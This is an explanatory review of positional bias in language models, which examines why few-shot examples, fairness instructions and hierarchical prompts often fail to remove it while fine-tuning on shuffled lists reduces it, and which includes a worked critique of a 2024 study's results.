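# Why few-shot examples, instructions and hierarchical prompts often fail to remove positional bias in language models

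## Positional bias and the prompt changes tried against it

Language models choosing one item from a list often favour certain positions regardless of which items are there, a tendency called positional bias. *Position-Aware Parameter Efficient Fine-Tuning Approach for Reducing Positional Bias in LLMs* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests for it with Amazon shopping records. The prompt named products a customer had already bought, then listed twenty others, and the model had to pick the one the customer went on to buy. The researchers moved the right product to different positions in the list. Vicuna-13b, an open model from 2023, picked it 93.1% of the time when it was first and 1.9% of the time when it was seventeenth.

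The obvious remedy is to reword the prompt, which takes little effort and needs no access to the model's internals. A user can add solved examples, ask for fairness, or tell the model to sort the listed candidates into groups first. Several research teams have tested such fixes in controlled experiments, and their results depend a good deal on the model and the measure of bias.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The prompt is all the text it receives before it answers, which here means the instructions, the list and the question. How the model responds depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training that a prompt doesn't change. Most current models are transformers, which process each token by weighing other tokens in the input, an operation called attention. A causal mask usually lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens.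 In a list of twenty products, the model can therefore use the other nineteen when it processes the last product, but none of them when it processes the first. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, a theoretical paper from 2025, attributes a bias toward early tokens to this mask.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, define the ideal from which a biased model departs. Take a question and K pieces of text, and let π and π′ be two ways of ordering the pieces. Write f(x_π) for the model's answer when the prompt x_π has the pieces in order π, y* for the correct answer, and M for a score that is 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise. The model is permutation invariant if, over a large set of questions,

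average of M(f(x_π), y*) ≈ average of M(f(x_π′), y*)

for any two orders. Positional bias is a failure of this equality. The definition makes sense only where order carries no information. If a search engine has put its best results at the top, a lean toward the top is reasonable.

Average results can also stay the same while individual answers change. In *Primacy Effect of ChatGPT*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to pick a label for a text from a list, then shuffled the list and asked again. The chosen label changed in 87.9% of cases on TACRED, a dataset with 42 labels for the relation between two names in a sentence, and in 35.7% of cases on a set of banking queries.

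### Two measures

Suppose researchers place the correct candidate at m different positions and record the model's accuracy at each, with mean μ and standard deviation s. Two numbers summarise the result:

position gap = highest accuracy − lowest accuracy, in percentage points

fluctuation = s / μ

Li and colleagues report the gap, while Zhang, Yang and colleagues report fluctuation. The fluctuation figures match the sample standard deviation, which divides by m − 1.

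In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo questions, each with twenty Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. Accuracy was 75.8% when that passage came first, 57.2% when it came fifth, 53.8% tenth, 55.4% fifteenth and 63.2% last. The position gap between the best and worst of these is 75.8 − 53.8 = 22.0 points. The mean is 61.1% and the standard deviation is 9.0 points, so the fluctuation (standard deviation divided by mean) is about 14.7%.

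The two measures can disagree because the same gap produces a higher fluctuation when accuracy is low. Accuracies of 5% and 10% at two positions give a gap of 5 points and a fluctuation of 47%, while accuracies of 85% and 90% give the same gap but a fluctuation of 4%. A prompt that halves accuracy at every position also halves the gap but does not change fluctuation. Anyone judging a fix therefore needs the accuracy at each position as well as the summary measure.

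High average accuracy also limits how large either number can be. With μ written as a fraction, the error rates at the m positions add up to m(1 − μ), and the bias is at its greatest when all of the errors fall at one position. Hence

position gap ≤ 100 × m(1 − μ)

fluctuation ≤ √m × (1 − μ) / μ

With five positions and an average of 95%, the gap can be at most 25 points and the fluctuation at most 11.8%. With an average of 60%, the gap can be as large as 100 points.

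Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues (2025), in *Position of Uncertainty*, tested two small models in five languages and found a pattern resembling this ceiling effect. With an ordinary prompt, both models answered about 95% of English questions correctly, with gaps of 1 to 2 points between positions. In Hindi, Llama3-8B's accuracy ranged from 64.4% to 72.9%, a gap of 8.5 points. The ceiling can't fully explain the difference, because Llama's English accuracy left room for a gap of about 17 points and the Hindi questions came from a different dataset. Still, a small gap on an easy test is weaker evidence that a model treats positions evenly than the same gap on a hard test.

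### The U-shape

Liu and colleagues published the best-known demonstration of positional bias. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and placed the passage containing each answer among related passages that did not. Accuracy was often highest when the right passage was at the beginning or end of the input and lowest when it was in the middle, which made a U-shaped curve. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of the questions correctly with no passages, which was better than it did when the answer was in the tenth of twenty passages.

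The depth of the U varied by model. With twenty passages, Claude-1.3's accuracy varied by only 4.2 points across positions. LongChat-13b fell from 68.6% with the passage first to 52.5% with it fifteenth and recovered only to 55.0% at the end, which is closer to a slope than to a U. The smallest Llama-2 model showed a bias only toward the end.

In the standard prompt, the question came after the passages, so the causal mask kept the model from using the question while it processed them. Liu and colleagues tried putting the question both before and after the material. This almost completely solved the problem on an artificial task, in which the model had to find one random identifier among as many as 300 and return the value paired with it. The accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo's long-context version rose from 45.6% at its worst position to 100%. On the Wikipedia questions, accuracy rose slightly when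 the right passage was at the very beginning and fell slightly when it was elsewhere. Repeating the question may therefore help a model match strings but do little when it has to judge which passage is relevant.

Li and colleagues repeated the twenty-passage design with eight more recent models, from Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, and still found a faint U shape in most of them. The gaps in English ranged from only 2.1 to 6.8 points.

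### Preferred positions

Zhang, Yang and colleagues doubted that the U-shape describes models in general. They looked at which position a model chose as well as how often it was right, and concluded that each model has a preferred position. Vicuna-13b leaned toward the first product in the list and LongChat-13b toward the eleventh. But LongChat did best on the Wikipedia questions when the answer came first, so the preference seems to vary with the task too.

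Other studies also found that the favoured position differs between models. Menschikov and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B generally did best with the relevant text last and Llama3-8B with it first. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had AI shopping agents choose among eight products. No choice was correct, so they randomised the positions and estimated how much each one added to a product's chance of being bought. In a plain text list, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first position and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third. On a web page with two rows, an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved its preference from the bottom row to the top. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) also reports that order effects in simulated shopping differ between models in size and direction. A prompt written to offset one model's preference could therefore make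 another model worse.

### Token bias

In a multiple-choice test, the first option usually carries the letter A, so a preference for a label can look exactly like a preference for a position. A model that picks the first option too often may favour the first position, or it may give the token "A" a high probability whatever the option contains. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, call the second tendency token bias. They devised a way to tell the two apart. To measure imbalance, they computed the share of questions the model got right when each letter was the correct answer, then took the standard deviation of those shares across letters.

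For GPT-3.5-Turbo on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, the imbalance was 5.5. Shuffling the letters, so that any letter could appear in any position, left it at 5.1. Removing the letters and having the model write out its chosen option cut it to 1.0, so most of this model's imbalance came from the letters. But Llama-30B kept a pronounced preference without letters, and Llama-2-70B's imbalance on MMLU rose slightly, perhaps because its letter and position biases had been partly cancelling each other. *Unveiling Selection Biases* (2024) reports separate rates of sensitivity to labels and order for Llama-2-7B, and which is larger depends on the subject. In abstract algebra the rate was 59.0 for labels and 26.0 for order; in conceptual physics it was 50.2 for labels and 80.0 for order.

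Many experiments cannot separate a preference for a label from a preference for a position. In *PageRecall* (2026), a question-answering system chose D, which was also the last option, for 22 of 50 questions. Moving the correct answer through all four places does not help if the letters stay in alphabetical order, a limit that *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges for its own test. The same limit applies to the multiple-choice results of Li and colleagues. The twenty-product prompt also numbers its candidates, so a preference for "[1]" cannot be distinguished from a preference for the first place.

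### The prompt changes and the reasons for them

Researchers have tried five main kinds of rewording, each with a plausible argument behind it.

Few-shot examples are solved cases placed in the prompt before the real question. Language models can learn a task from a handful of them without any change to their weights. Zhang, Yang and colleagues hoped that examples would also guide a model to the relevant candidate wherever it appeared. But if the correct answers in the examples fall mostly under one label or in one position, the model may copy that pattern.

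A debiasing instruction asks the model to ignore order or to treat all candidates fairly. Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5-Turbo that the options had been shuffled and that it should "consider them fairly and without bias". One argument for such instructions is that a model trained on many ranked search results may treat early items as more useful, and telling it that the order is random removes the reason to do so. Liu and colleagues tested this idea on the Wikipedia questions by shuffling the irrelevant passages and stating in the prompt that the order was random. Accuracy fell slightly when the right passage came first and rose slightly when it came in the middle or at the end, but the U-shape remained. They changed the order and the wording together, so the added statement may not have caused even these small shifts.

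Models give too little attention to the middle of a long input. *Attention Instruction* (Zhang, Meng and Collier, 2024) proposed that an explicit request might redirect that attention in models trained to follow instructions. The prompts added two sentences, one saying where the answer was and one telling the model to rely mainly on that part. Some versions identified the part with a position word such as "midsection", and others used a document number. This approach is of limited practical use because a user who knows where the answer is seldom needs the model to find it.

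A hierarchical prompt divides the choice into smaller ones. Zhang, Yang and colleagues suspected that the length of the input and the number of candidates contributed to positional bias. In a single prompt, they told the model to split the twenty products into five groups of four, pick the most likely product in each group, and then choose among the five winners. The model still received the whole list in its original order and had to do the grouping itself.

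Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, often with no more than "Let's think step by step". Li and colleagues give the usual reason to expect it to help, that more thorough reasoning should leave less room for a preference unrelated to content. Wang and colleagues saw no benefit from it in GPT-3.5-Turbo and suggested that the written steps may delay the answer and still carry the same bias.

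## The 2024 experiment on few-shot examples and hierarchical grouping

The twenty-product task described above comes from a study released in April 2024 by Zhang and colleagues at Amazon and Emory University. They used the task to test two of the prompt changes, few-shot examples and the hierarchical prompt. They concluded that neither could overcome a model's preference for certain positions, but that further training could.

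The results are now partly of historical interest, because all three models date from 2023. Vicuna-13b-v1.5-16k and Longchat-13b-16k are open models with 13 billion weights, and GPT-3.5-turbo-16k was a commercial model from OpenAI. Each could take in about 16,000 tokens. Some newer models, such as DeepSeek-V4 in the tests by Li and colleagues, show far less positional bias, but the bias may persist with shopping lists. *Reasoning to Rank* (2026) describes a close repeat of the 2024 task with DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The researchers placed the right product first, tenth or twentieth in a list of twenty musical products, and DeepSeek-R1 ranked it noticeably higher when it came first.

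### Two tasks with twenty candidates

The study also included a citation task. The model received the title and abstract of a research paper and had to choose which of twenty other papers the first one cited. The researchers picked the nineteen wrong papers at random. The prompts averaged about 4,200 words for shopping and 6,200 for citations. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time in either task.

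Zhang and colleagues placed the correct candidate at position 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 or 20 and measured accuracy at each. To define a preferred position precisely, let c be the position of the correct candidate and i the position that the model chooses. Then

P(i | c) = share of questions on which the model chooses position i when the correct candidate is at c

Accuracy when the correct answer is at position c is P(c | c), and fluctuation depends only on these accuracies. If the model prefers position i, it chooses i often wherever the correct answer is, so P(i | c) is high even when i ≠ c.

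### The claim that each model has a preferred position

On the shopping task, Vicuna's choices clustered around both the correct position and its preferred position, the first. Zhang and colleagues argued that preferences for particular positions, such as Longchat's for the eleventh, explain positional bias better than the U-shape that Liu and colleagues had described.

Longchat's accuracy does not fit this argument very well. The model found the correct product 42.6% of the time at position 1 and 26.1% at position 20, but only 10.5% at position 9 and 14.2% at position 13. Its accuracy was therefore U-shaped, with the low part around position 11, which Longchat supposedly preferred, although the researchers did not measure accuracy at that position.

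Both descriptions could be true, because how often a model chooses a position is a different measure from how accurate it is there. A model that defaults to the eleventh product when it can't identify the correct one will give many wrong answers at that position, but it may still identify correct products most easily at the start of the list. The plots show that Longchat favoured one position when guessing, but they don't rule out lower accuracy in the middle.

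The pattern also changed with the task. On citations, Longchat's accuracy followed an inverted U, rising from 1.6% at position 1 to 16.8% at position 13 and falling to 2.2% at position 20. Vicuna did best at position 1 on both tasks. Menschikov and colleagues later concluded from two other models that positional bias depends mainly on the model, with some variation between languages. Longchat's reversal adds to the evidence that the task matters too, so a preference measured on one kind of list may not predict the bias on another.

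### How much accuracy can come from position alone

A model can score surprisingly well on this test without using the candidates at all. Suppose it chooses position i with a fixed probability p_i, whatever product is there. Its accuracy when the correct product is at position i is then simply p_i. The probabilities for all twenty positions add up to 1, so those for the six tested positions cannot add up to more:

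p₁ + p₅ + p₉ + p₁₃ + p₁₇ + p₂₀ ≤ 1

The mean accuracy of such a model over the six positions is therefore at most 1/6, or 16.7%. A mean clearly above 16.7% is evidence that the model used the content of the list, while a lower mean leaves open the possibility that it ignored the content. With the plain prompt, the means on the shopping task were 19.8% for Longchat, 22.7% for Vicuna and 40.0% for GPT-3.5.

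A model that always picks the first product scores 100% at position 1 and 0% at the other five. Its mean accuracy is 16.7% and the sample standard deviation is 40.8 points, which gives a fluctuation of √6, or 245%, the highest possible for six accuracies.

### Few-shot examples

Zhang and colleagues put one, three or five solved examples before the real question and compared the results with the plain prompt. They published the accuracy at each position but no means or fluctuations for this experiment. Those are in the last two columns below, calculated from their accuracy figures, with fluctuation as the sample standard deviation. The numbered columns give accuracy when the correct product was at that position, and all numbers are percentages.

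| Model | Examples | 1 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 17 | 20 | Mean | Fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longchat | 0 | 42.6 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 14.2 | 12.7 | 26.1 | 19.8 | 63 |
| Longchat | 1 | 62.0 | 22.3 | 16.7 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 33.8 | 27.7 | 66 |
| Longchat | 3 | 59.4 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 26.9 | 23.8 | 77 |
| Longchat | 5 | 66.9 | 17.5 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 10.0 | 22.8 | 23.2 | 94 |
| Vicuna | 0 | 93.1 | 20.7 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 22.7 | 155 |
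| Vicuna | 1 | 83.2 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 14.3 | 237 |
| Vicuna | 3 | 87.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 14.9 | 238 |
| Vicuna | 5 | 90.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 15.3 | 241 |

According to Zhang and colleagues, examples generally improved accuracy but did not reduce positional bias. However, only one of the two models, Longchat, became more accurate. The bias persisted in both, and fluctuation rose each time the researchers added examples.

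Adding one example raised Longchat's accuracy at all six positions. It helped most at position 1, so the position gap widened from 32.1 to 47.0 points, while fluctuation barely changed. With five examples, accuracy was 24.3 points higher at position 1 than with the plain prompt, but about 3 points lower at positions 13, 17 and 20.

Vicuna's mean accuracy fell by about a third, and it now behaved almost like a model that always picks the first product. With any number of examples, it was right at least 83% of the time when the correct product came first and at most 1.4% of the time otherwise, well below the 16.7% expected from random guessing. Its mean also fell below 16.7%, so these scores give no evidence that it was still using the product descriptions.

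With one example, Vicuna's accuracy at position 1 fell by 9.9 points. Accuracy at the worst position was already so close to zero that it could hardly fall, so the position gap shrank from 91.2 to 83.2 points. Judged by the gap alone, this loss of accuracy would look like an improvement.

The paper does not state where the correct products stood in the examples. If those products mostly came first, the examples would have reinforced Vicuna's existing preference. *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model With Embarrassingly Simple Permutations* (2023) reports a test that controlled this factor. The researchers gave InternLM-7B, another open model from 2023, solved multiple-choice questions and varied which letter was correct in them. When the answers in the examples moved from A to D, the model's accuracy on new questions with the answer at D rose from 43.4% to 51.2%. Its accuracy on questions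 with the answer at B fell from 74.8% to 69.4%, though B remained the best position. Effects of this size could explain part of Longchat's gain at position 1, but could hardly explain Vicuna's near-total collapse at the other positions.

The length of the examples is also uncertain. If each one contained a full product list, three examples and the question would total about 16,800 words, more than a 16,000-token model can take in. The researchers may have used shorter examples, or the longer prompts may have exceeded the limit. Exceeding it could help explain why Longchat did better with one example than with three or five.

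### The hierarchical prompt

With the hierarchical prompt, the model had to pick a winner from each of five groups. The groups followed the order of the list, with products 1 to 4 in the first group, 5 to 8 in the second, and so on. The table compares this prompt with the plain one. The last three columns are again calculated from the published accuracies. The gap is in percentage points, and all other values are percentages.

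| Model | Prompt | 1 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 17 | 20 | Mean | Gap | Fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longchat | Plain | 42.6 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 14.2 | 12.7 | 26.1 | 19.8 | 32.1 | 63 |
| Longchat | Hierarchical | 13.1 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 6.9 | 14.9 | 7.2 | 12.7 | 77 |
| Vicuna | Plain | 93.1 | 20.7 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 22.7 | 91.2 | 155 |
| Vicuna | Hierarchical | 17.9 | 1.2 | 4.1 | 28.0 | 21.2 | 26.8 | 16.5 | 26.8 | 69 |
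| GPT-3.5 | Plain | 44.0 | 50.7 | 49.5 | 35.4 | 31.5 | 28.8 | 40.0 | 21.9 | 23 |
| GPT-3.5 | Hierarchical | 24.5 | 14.7 | 13.3 | 9.2 | 9.5 | 13.8 | 14.2 | 15.3 | 39 |

Mean accuracy fell in all three models. GPT-3.5, which had done best with the plain prompt, lost almost two thirds of its accuracy. All three means were now below 16.7%, so a model that ignored the products and chose by position could have matched any of them.

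With this prompt, the position gap narrowed in every model, but fluctuation, the other measure of bias, rose in Longchat and GPT-3.5. It rose in GPT-3.5 because the standard deviation fell from 9.4 to 5.6 points while the mean fell proportionally further. The model's results varied less in absolute terms mainly because it now answered incorrectly at nearly every position.

The hierarchical prompt reduced positional bias only in Vicuna, where fluctuation fell from 155% to 69%. It weakened the model's very strong preference for the first position and moved its best results toward the end of the list. Accuracy at position 1 dropped from 93.1% to 17.9%, while accuracy at positions 13, 17 and 20 rose from single figures to between 21% and 28%. The best position also changed in the other two models, from first to last in Longchat and from fifth to first in GPT-3.5. The prompt could therefore change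 which position a model preferred, but none of the three came to treat the positions evenly.

Zhang and colleagues suggested that the models could not follow such complex instructions within a single prompt. Another possible explanation is that the prompt described the groups but then asked for only one product, so the model had no reason to write down the five group winners. A model that answered as asked would have had to do all the comparisons internally before naming its choice. The researchers did not test a version that asked for the intermediate winners, so the results don't show whether the method failed because of the grouping itself or because the models didn't write out the intermediate steps.

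The choice of test positions is also a problem, because five of the six (1, 5, 9, 13 and 17) come first in their group and only position 20 does not. If a model followed the instructions but favoured the first product in every group, this test would mostly miss the bias. The model might even appear accurate, because at those five positions it would choose the correct product whenever that product's group won. Vicuna's accuracies under the hierarchical prompt add up to 99.2%, just under the limit for a model that ignores content. Either this bias or a real but weak use of the product descriptions could produce that total. The distribution of Vicuna's wrong choices under this prompt would help to distinguish the two explanations, but Zhang and colleagues plotted choices only for the plain prompt.

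Later evidence partly supports the idea behind the prompt, that positional bias grows with the number of candidates and the length of the input. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested lists of 5 to 160 candidates and found that bias toward early candidates grew with the number of candidates. Input length had a less consistent effect. Adding 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 1.5 points on one task and lowered it by 8.5 on another. *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025) found a similar pattern with films. A score for the consistency of a model's recommendations fell from 0.71 with ten candidates to 0.51 with thirty.

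But the hierarchical prompt did not shorten the list. Lin and colleagues had more success when they ran the selection in separate stages, each over a small group.

### Training on shuffled lists

Zhang and colleagues suspected that models learn to prefer certain positions from their training data, for example because texts often put important information at the start. They therefore tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, on lists in many different orders.

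The researchers took lists whose correct answers were known, shuffled each one several times so that the correct candidate landed in different positions, and trained the model to give the right answer each time. A model that relies on position does badly on such data, because position no longer predicts the answer. The training sets contained 2,000 shopping cases, with five orderings of each list, and 10,000 citation cases, with three. In principle, every candidate should appear in every position, but three or five orderings of a twenty-item list are too few for that, so the positions can balance out only across the whole training set.

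The researchers compared three ways of storing what the model learned. All three left the original weights unchanged and trained a small number of additional values.

Prompt tuning places a set of trained vectors, called a soft prompt, in front of the input. A model turns every token of text into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. The vectors in a soft prompt are the same size, but they are supplied directly and need not correspond to any word.

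The researchers' own variant, location encoding, also uses a soft prompt but builds it from the positions of the candidates. If S_i is the relative position of candidate i in the input, a small neural network f with trainable values θ converts it into a vector:

A_i = f_θ(S_i)

The model then receives the vectors A, the instructions P and the candidates X₁ to X₂₀ in one sequence:

[A, P, X₁, X₂, …, X₂₀]

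LoRA, a widely used fine-tuning method, adds small trained matrices to the model's existing matrices, which changes the calculations the model performs on every input. It had about 125 million trainable values here, equal to 0.95% of the model's size. The two soft-prompt methods had 5.25 million each, or 0.04%.

Each cell below gives the mean accuracy over the six positions, followed by the fluctuation, both in percent.

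| Task | Model | Before training | Prompt tuning | Location encoding | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Longchat | 25.1 / 27.8 | 73.8 / 6.4 | 76.6 / 5.8 | 82.7 / 2.5 |
| Shopping | Vicuna | 31.1 / 89.8 | 75.6 / 8.9 | 79.0 / 6.8 | 83.7 / 1.8 |
| Citations | Longchat | 8.6 / 76.0 | 72.8 / 3.3 | 76.5 / 1.4 | 81.7 / 1.0 |
| Citations | Vicuna | 15.8 / 40.6 | 74.3 / 3.3 | 76.7 / 1.8 | 83.5 / 1.5 |

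Fluctuation fell in every case. The paper's headline reduction of over 56% appears to be an average in percentage points. Relative to the starting values, the reductions range from 77% to 99%. LoRA did best throughout. Location encoding did consistently but only slightly better than ordinary prompt tuning, with accuracy about 3 points higher and fluctuation about 1.5 points lower on average.

Some bias remained on the shopping task. After prompt tuning, Vicuna was right 88.1% of the time when the correct product was listed first and 69.8% when it was fifth. Longchat also still scored best when the correct product was first. LoRA narrowed the gap between the best and worst positions to 3.7 points in Vicuna and 5.6 in Longchat.

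### Why the soft prompts complicate the conclusion

The prompt-tuning results are hard to reconcile with the claim that prompts cannot overcome a preference held in the weights. On citations, a soft prompt cut fluctuation from 76% to 3% in Longchat and from 41% to 3% in Vicuna. The models' weights stayed frozen and only their input changed, so the original weights were capable of much more even behaviour given the right input. The experiments with written prompts show only that a few particular wordings did not produce this behaviour.

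A soft prompt is still very different from advice a user might type. Training produced it by adjusting millions of values over thousands of solved cases, and using it requires access to the model's internal vectors. These experiments were not designed to determine whether any sequence of ordinary words could have the same effect, which is partly a theoretical question.

Much of the fall in fluctuation also came from better accuracy. Before training, both models averaged less than 16.7% on citations, so neither had clearly shown that it could do the task. Prompt tuning raised Longchat's mean from 8.6% to 72.8%. If its standard deviation had stayed at 6.5 points, this rise alone would have cut its fluctuation from 76% to 9%. The standard deviation also fell, to 2.4 points, which brought fluctuation down to 3%. The figures for Vicuna are almost the same. The soft prompt reduced the differences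 between positions by a little over 60%, which is less than the drop of 90% or more in fluctuation.

### The missing comparison

Zhang and colleagues did not report results for a model trained on the same cases without shuffling. That model would also have learned the task, and that alone might have reduced its positional bias. Their figures therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from shuffling.

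Two other studies include this comparison. *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model* fine-tuned Llama2-7B on multiple-choice questions, with the options either in their original order or in every possible order. It measured ordinary accuracy and accuracy under each question's least favourable option order. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the model scored 47.0% and 8.0% before fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised these scores to 51.4% and 15.0%, leaving most of the gap. Fine-tuning on reordered options raised them to 67.6% and 47.7%, but that model also saw many more versions of each question, so some of its advantage may have come from extra training.

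In *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights to sort twenty passages by their relevance to a query. In their training data, relevant passages tended to come early in the list. A model trained on this order did much worse as the relevant passage moved from first to last. Randomly shuffling the training passages reduced the decline, and spreading them evenly over the positions reduced it further. The researchers also tested each model on ten collections, first with the passages in search-engine order and then shuffled. Without shuffling in training, the average ranking-quality score (out of 100) fell from 50.2 to 40.3. With random shuffling it fell from 51.6 to 49.8, and with evenly spread positions it stayed at 51.9.

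These comparisons make it likely that shuffling also accounted for much of the effect in the 2024 study. However, they involve different models and tasks, and Qiao and colleagues started from data that favoured early positions. Ordinary training may do less harm when the correct answers are spread evenly.

### Errors in the baseline figures

The results for the untrained models on the shopping task probably contain a copying error. In the table that reports the effects of training, Longchat and Vicuna have exactly the same accuracy at four of the six positions: 21.1% at position 9, 20.5% at 13, 17.1% at 17 and 34.1% at 20. Four consecutive matches to a tenth of a point are unlikely for two models with such different preferences.

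These figures also conflict with the plain-prompt results in the few-shot experiment, which used the same models and task. There, the fluctuation was 63% rather than 28% for Longchat, and 155% rather than 90% for Vicuna. The paper does not explain the difference. If the few-shot figures are correct, training reduced the bias by more than Zhang and colleagues reported. The paper gives only one set of citation results, so those are safer evidence of the soft prompts' effect.

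## Other tests of examples and instructions

The Amazon researchers tried few-shot examples on only two models and one kind of list, so Vicuna's collapse might be specific to that model. Other teams have tested examples and instructions on dozens of models, in tasks ranging from answering exam questions to comparing chatbot answers. Several found improvements, although the bias often moved to another position instead of disappearing.

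### Biases that come from the examples

A model may copy the answer from a solved example. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Calibrate Before Use*, using GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. In one task, the model read four short reviews labelled positive or negative and then labelled a fifth. Changing only the order of the four examples could move the accuracy of a version with 2.7 billion weights from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%.

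GPT-3 was biased towards the label that appeared most often in the examples and towards the one that appeared last. The last label could have the stronger effect. When the examples were three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. In a test of factual recall with four examples, it repeated the first example's answer 8.5 percentage points more often than it was correct, and the fourth's 16.1 points more often.

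For the same reason, one example can be worse than none. On a task with fourteen topic labels, mean accuracy fell from 36.0% without examples to 25.9% with one. Zhao and colleagues traced such drops to the model's tendency to repeat the only label it had seen. Adding more examples did not reliably reduce the variation in results, which was still wide with sixteen.

These effects can cause positional bias in multiple-choice prompts, where letters usually mark positions. If the answer to the last example is D, a model that copies recent labels will lean toward the fourth option on the next question.

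The examples mostly shifted all of the model's predictions toward one label by a similar amount, so the researchers could measure the shift and correct for it. They replaced the review with an input that has no content, such as "N/A", and recorded the probability c_i that the model gave to each label i. For a real review with probabilities p_i, they chose the label with the highest value of

p_i / c_i

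With one pair of examples, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. To correct for this bias, each label's probability is divided by the probability that label received for "N/A". A review that scored 60% positive would then count as negative, because its positive score (0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97) is lower than its negative score (0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05). This correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, but it requires the model's output probabilities, which someone typing into a chatbot does not see.

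### Where the examples stand in the prompt

Chat models usually receive a system prompt with general instructions, followed by the user's message. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) gave ten open models the same five examples in four places. The table shows average percentage accuracy on MMLU, the exam-style benchmark.

| Place of the examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No examples | 33.6 |
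| Start of the system prompt | 68.9 |
| End of the system prompt | 69.5 |
| Start of the user's message, before the question | 68.7 |
| End of the user's message, after the question | 45.2 |

Cobbina and Zhou concluded that, across their eight tasks, placing examples at the start of the prompt gives the most accurate and stable results. Their significance tests on MMLU support only the simpler rule of placing examples before the question. The three placements before the question were statistically indistinguishable, and each beat the placement after it by roughly 20 points.

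The large gain over a prompt without examples is harder to interpret. The average without examples was 33.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, even though some of the models had 70 billion weights or more. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues measured 64.0% on the same benchmark for the older Llama-2-70B, also without examples. Perhaps the examples mainly taught the models the answer format the scoring program expected.

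The best place for the examples also varied between models. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, Cobbina and Zhou moved the examples from the start of the system prompt to the end of the user's message. The share of improved answers fell from 42.0% to 11% for Llama3-3B but rose from 21.5% to 88% for Llama3-70B. Larger models generally changed fewer answers when the examples moved, but not on every task. Qwen-72B, the largest model in the study, still changed more than half of its GSM8K answers. A user who adds examples to reduce positional bias may therefore need to put them in different places for different models.

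### Examples for a model that acts as judge

Examples did much better when the model was grading other models. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave a judge model a question and two answers, and asked which answer was better or whether they tied. To make the test hard, they had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice, so the two answers were very similar. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and they counted its verdict as consistent if it was the same in both orders.

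They then added three solved judgments to the prompt, one won by the first answer, one won by the second, and one tied. The values in the table are percentages, and the small remainders are replies in the wrong format.

| Judge | Examples | Consistent | Favours first answer | Favours second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 0 | 23.8 | 75.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude-v1 | 3 | 63.7 | 21.2 | 11.2 |
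| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 46.2 | 50.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3 | 55.0 | 16.2 | 28.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 65.0 | 30.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 77.5 | 10.0 | 12.5 |

With the examples, all three judges became more consistent, and Claude-v1 improved by almost 40 points. The bias toward the first answer nearly vanished in GPT-4, but in GPT-3.5 the examples partly replaced it with a bias toward the second answer. Covering the three verdicts equally probably helped, because it left no majority label for the judge to copy.

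Zheng, Chiang and colleagues pointed out that a consistent judge can still be inaccurate. A judge that declared every pair a tie, for example, would be perfectly consistent. One of the examples in the prompt was a tie, so the judges may have declared more ties, which could often be the right verdict on such similar answers. GPT-4 agreed with human verdicts about as often with the examples as without them. The examples also made the prompt four times as expensive, and the researchers left them out of their main experiments.

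### Instructions to be fair

The judges' standard prompt instructed them to avoid position biases and to make sure that the order of the answers did not influence their decision. GPT-4 still favoured the first answer in 30% of cases.

The researchers also tried a shorter prompt that left out this instruction and a request to explain the verdict. Consistency fell from 65.0% to 62.5% in GPT-4, from 46.2% to 38.8% in GPT-3.5 and from 23.8% to 22.5% in Claude-v1. With 80 questions, these drops amount to two, six and one changed results. Together, the instruction and the request made little difference, and the test cannot separate their effects.

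Renaming the two assistants in the prompt helped Claude-v1 far more, raising its consistency from 23.8% to 56.2%. The model then leaned toward the second answer, so much of its apparent preference for the first had been a preference for the name "Assistant A". GPT-4 hardly changed, which suggests that its bias was related to position.

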